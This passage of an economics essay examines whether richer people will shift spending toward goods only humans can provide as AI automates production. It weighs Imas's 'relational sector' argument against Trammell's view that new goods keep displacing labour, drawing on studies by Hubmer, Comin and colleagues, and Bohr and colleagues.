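Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity for comparing rich and poor countries, or the same country in different decades. He objects to using it to compare possible futures with different technologies, as people do when they ask how much AI will raise growth. GDP can grow by 2 per cent even when machines have made most goods nearly free, if people now spend their money on the few things still scarce. Productive capacity can also diverge from GDP. When capital and labour are complements in making consumer goods, the stock of self-building machines can keep growing by 30 per cent a year while GDP growth slows.

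The previous section's ceilings come from the price effect alone and assume homothetic preferences, so within that model they limit prosperity as well as GDP. But if Engel's law causes part of a slowdown, the fall in measured growth could overstate or understate the loss of prosperity.

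## Will richer people keep turning to goods that machines cannot make?

Growth models need an assumption about whether richer people will turn to goods that machines cannot make. Spending data show clearly that people buy different things as they get richer, but the evidence that they buy more human labour for its own sake is much weaker.

### How much of past structural change came from rising income?

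In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) cites an estimate by Comin and colleagues that income effects account for over 75 per cent of structural change. That figure appears in the October 2019 version of their paper. The June 2020 version gives over 73 per cent and defines the figure more narrowly, as a share of the changes within countries that the model predicts.

Comin and colleagues studied employment in 39 countries since the Second World War, with an average of 42 years of data for each. In their model, relative prices account for only 2 per cent of the predicted changes in farming employment relative to manufacturing. For services relative to manufacturing, the comparison closer to the AI question, prices account for 27 per cent and income for the other 73. But the model accounts for only 57 per cent of the actual variation in services employment relative to manufacturing,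 compared with 97 per cent for farming. An earlier study of the United States by Timo Boppart found that income and price effects were about equally important. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Boppart's assumption that buyers respond less and less to the price of services as the economy grows.

The exact split between income and price effects is uncertain, but price effects alone cannot explain the shift toward services. Alder, Boppart and Müller, in *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data*, note that food in the United States has become cheaper relative to services since about 1950, yet Americans have bought less of it relative to services.

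Their data also show that a luxury can stop being one. Manufactured goods rose from 24 per cent of American consumer spending in 1900 to 39 per cent in 1950, then fell to 26 per cent by 2014. Services rose from 34 to 39 per cent between 1900 and 1950, then reached 67 per cent by 2014. Someone in 1900 who extrapolated from what richer households bought would probably have expected the share spent on manufactured goods to keep rising, which it did for only about fifty years.

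### Do richer households buy more human labour?

Spending more on services does not necessarily mean spending more on human labour. In Comin and colleagues' household data, services include housing, utilities and television subscriptions. Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023) instead measures how much labour each household's spending pays for. He combines American household budgets with national accounts that trace each product through its supply chain, so the labour in a car includes work done at the companies that supplied its parts. The 2018 version of the paper covers about 92,000 households between 1980 and 2015. In it, Hubmer finds that labour's share of what households buy is 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th.

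The table gives some averages for 1982 to 2012 from Hubmer's supplement to the published paper.

| Category | Share of US consumer spending | Labour's share of the price | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 15% | 17% | 0.5 |
| Retail trade | 11% | 72% | 0.7 |
| Cars, electronics and similar goods | 6% | 66% | 1.2 |
| Health care and social assistance | 17% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Education | 3% | 79% | 1.4 |
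| Finance and insurance | 6% | 63% | 1.7 |
| Restaurants and hotels | 6% | 71% | 1.7 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1% | 66% | 2.0 |

Education, health care and restaurants are luxuries that contain a lot of labour, while housing is a necessity that contains little. But cars and electronics contain as much labour as the arts, and people don't buy cars for the human work in them. Hubmer measures how much labour production currently requires, not how much buyers want. When he divides spending into just manufactured goods and services, the link between income elasticity and labour almost disappears, because the two groups have similar labour shares. The broad shift that Comin and colleagues explain is therefore weak evidence of a growing taste for human work. Part of Hubmer's own result may also reflect schooling and occupation more than income, since the link weakens by about a fifth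 when he controls for them.

Changes in demand have not been strong enough to protect labour's share either. Between 1982 and 2012, changes in what Americans bought raised the labour share of consumption by 3.0 percentage points, or about 0.1 points a year. Over the same period, declines in labour's share within individual goods subtracted 8.5 points, for a net fall of 5.5. Hubmer attributes these declines to companies replacing workers with equipment as it became cheaper. Equipment prices fell relative to consumer goods by about 3 per cent a year before 1982 and 6 per cent afterwards. Until about 1980, the effects of changing demand and of replacing workers roughly cancelled out.

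### Imas's relational sector

Imas argues that AI could shift more demand toward goods and services in which the human provider is part of the value. Imas calls these the "relational sector", which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft work as well as the arts. When AI automates the production of standard commodities, their prices fall and real incomes rise, so people who already have plenty of commodities spend more on the relational sector. If this sector also remains hard to automate, Baumol's cost disease raises its share of spending further.

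He expects this demand to be hard to satisfy because much of it is comparative. People want things partly because others want them and cannot have them, and general abundance does not remove that motive.

Imas's evidence from household budgets agrees with Hubmer's. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. He also describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

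Imas also cites experiments from *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024), in which people would pay more for a good when the experimenters barred others from acquiring it. Imas says willingness to pay roughly doubled, while Chicago Booth, his business school, puts the premium at 50 per cent or more. Participants were anonymous and the exclusions were random, so the effect did not come from showing off or from treating scarcity as a sign of quality.

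These results are good evidence that people value exclusivity, but machine-made goods can be exclusive too, since a company can choose to make only ten copies of a watch. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the role of AI more directly. They asked people to bid for art prints, and varied the number of copies and the amount of AI involvement stated in the description. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 per cent and of AI-generated work by 21 per cent, so AI involvement cut the exclusivity premium by about half.

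The human premium also depends on what buyers know. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023), participants valued art labelled human-made above art labelled AI-made, even when AI had only assisted a human artist. But when nothing mentioned AI, they did not value the same unlabelled work more highly, according to Columbia Business School. A market for human-made goods would therefore need labels that buyers trust, at least where they cannot see the person at work.

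The experiments show that some buyers will pay more for human-made goods, but not that this premium grows with income, which would make the goods luxuries.

Imas uses the argument to predict that human work will persist, not that growth will slow. His prediction can hold even if labour's share of national income falls, as long as the relational sector remains a substantial part of the economy. A cap on growth requires more, because the share of spending on hard-to-automate goods has to keep rising.

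### Trammell's reply: new goods

Philip Trammell accepts that people value what he calls human-intrinsic goods, such as concerts with human performers. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he even shows how a mild taste for them could take over the economy. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human-intrinsic goods. A person's satisfaction is

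N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can ever provide. Suppose that L stays at 1, because the number of human workers per person is limited. Prices reflect the value of one more unit of each good, so spending on machine-made goods relative to human-intrinsic goods is K × e^(1 − K/N). The table shows what happens to the human share of spending as machine-made goods become more plentiful.

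| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Human share of spending if N stays at 10 | Human share of spending if N rises in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In the middle column, people eventually have so many machine-made goods that additional ones are almost worthless to them, and they spend nearly all their money on human providers. This happens even though human-intrinsic goods can never provide more than a tenth of the satisfaction that machine-made goods can.

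Trammell thinks the last column is closer to history, because inventors keep creating new goods, which raises N. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will eventually spend all their money on singers, since they can use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses. A thousand years later, almost no spending goes to singers. People bought cars and smartphones instead, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6 per cent.

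Trammell makes the same objection to Imas's evidence from household budgets. In a comment under Imas's essay, he writes that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages. But comparing rich and poor at one time holds the set of available goods fixed. It shows what people would buy if they had more money but no new goods to choose from, whereas AI is likely to speed up invention.

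Trammell adds that human services take up the buyer's time as well as money. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not switch to one with a human driver even if that ride were free. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at a mediocre play means giving up more enjoyment, whatever the ticket price. The desire for status need not increase spending on human labour either, because rich people can compete by owning companies, sports teams or scarce land.

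He does not claim to be certain. People pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch machines, and he accepts that no invention may ever displace the best human players. He expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in labour's share of income but not to reverse it.

### Does the evidence favour Imas or Trammell?

Imas answers that performers are too narrow a test. The relational sector also includes care, education and hospitality, which employ tens of millions of Americans. He expects people to pay mainly for the human part of these jobs once machines take over the routine parts. He also argues that today's rich are a better guide than medieval lords, because they already live among cheap mass-produced goods and still spend more on human services. In his view, craftsmen lost out to factories because most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods.

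Trammell replies that today's rich still cannot buy things that nobody has invented. This seems right, and it is supported by the history of manufactured goods, whose share of spending rose for decades and then fell as people got richer still. But new goods need not reduce the demand for labour. Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, explain labour's continued importance with a model in which demand keeps moving towards more sophisticated goods as automation advances. Whether labour remains important depends on whether AI can make the new goods from the start.

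Trammell also reads Hubmer's results as evidence for his own view, because he thinks the labour share within each category is falling partly as new, more capital-intensive products replace old ones. Hubmer's data cannot confirm this, because his model has a fixed list of goods and he attributes the fall to cheaper equipment.

The evidence on performers, where the human is hardest to replace, supports Trammell's view, but the evidence on care and education supports neither view. Americans spend heavily on nurses and teachers, and richer households spend proportionally more. But until recently no machine could do most of that work, so we can't tell from the spending data how much people value having a person there and how much they value getting the job done. Trammell concedes that the relational share may have risen a great deal over time if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational.

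Cases where buyers can choose between a person and a machine are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. People spend more in total on films than on live theatre, even though a theatre ticket often costs more. Chess fans prefer to watch human players, although machines play better. Starbucks customers seem to have wanted more human service, but that is one company's experience.

### Research follows the money

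If spending moves towards hard-to-automate goods, companies have more reason to automate them. Bohr, Mestieri and Yavuz (2023) build a growth model around this response in *Engel's Treadmill*. As incomes rise, people spend more on luxuries, and the larger market attracts research. The research makes those luxuries cheaper and raises real incomes further. People come to regard them as necessities and turn to other luxuries, and research shifts to those. Individual sectors rise and decline, but the economy as a whole grows at a steady rate.

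Work by Bohr and colleagues directly challenges the demand argument, which holds that spending shifts toward sectors where productivity grows slowly. They test their model on prices for 150 categories of American consumer spending from the late 1950s to the late 2010s. Prices rose less, on average, in categories with higher income elasticities, even after the researchers allowed for general differences between goods and services. Patents also grew faster between 1974 and 2015 in industries with higher income elasticities.

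These are correlations, and researchers may have worked where progress was easiest. But Bohr and colleagues cite a study of Chinese durable goods that found that market size had a sizeable causal effect on innovation. *Product innovations and inflation in the U.S. retail sector have magnified inequality*, by Xavier Jaravel for Equitable Growth, also fits the model. It finds that richer households experienced lower inflation between 2004 and 2015, with a similar trend in their overall spending back to 1953.

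But productivity has barely grown in some luxury services, including hospitals, schools and restaurants, although decades of rising spending should have made research into them very profitable. The model assumes that research can improve every sector, so it cannot explain why these services lagged so far behind.

### What machines cannot yet do, and what buyers want only from people

Some of these services have lagged because the work is technically difficult. Patients want an accurate diagnosis and a successful operation, and parents want their children to learn to read. If machines can safely deliver those results, many buyers will probably accept them, though laws and professional rules may delay the change. Automation should eventually reach such work, and AI may speed that up by making research cheaper.

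Research cannot automate a good that buyers want only from a person. A robot that plays football perfectly does not supply a match between human teams, and the same may be true of a religious service or a handmade gift. Research can still affect these goods indirectly. Broadcasting raises output per player by letting one match reach millions of people, and new forms of entertainment compete for the audience's time. Both are less reliable than automation because they work only if viewers accept the broadcast or the alternative.

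Many jobs combine tasks that people want a human to do with tasks they might leave to a machine. A nurse gives injections, watches for signs of deterioration and comforts frightened patients. A patient who insists on a person for the comfort may not mind a machine doing the rest.

Growth depends heavily on how much of this spending requires a human provider. In Hubmer's data, health care, education, restaurants and hotels, and the arts average about 27 per cent of consumer spending in total. Suppose buyers insist on a person for only a quarter of that, and machines can make everything else. Human-only goods then start at 7 per cent of spending, instead of the 30 per cent assumed in the earlier ten-year example. With the other assumptions of the strong-luxury case unchanged, their share reaches 51 per cent after ten years instead of 79, and growth is still about 15 per cent a year instead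 of 7. Growth falls to 7 per cent about six years later, but by then real consumption has risen roughly 20-fold, compared with fourfold when growth reached that rate in the earlier example.
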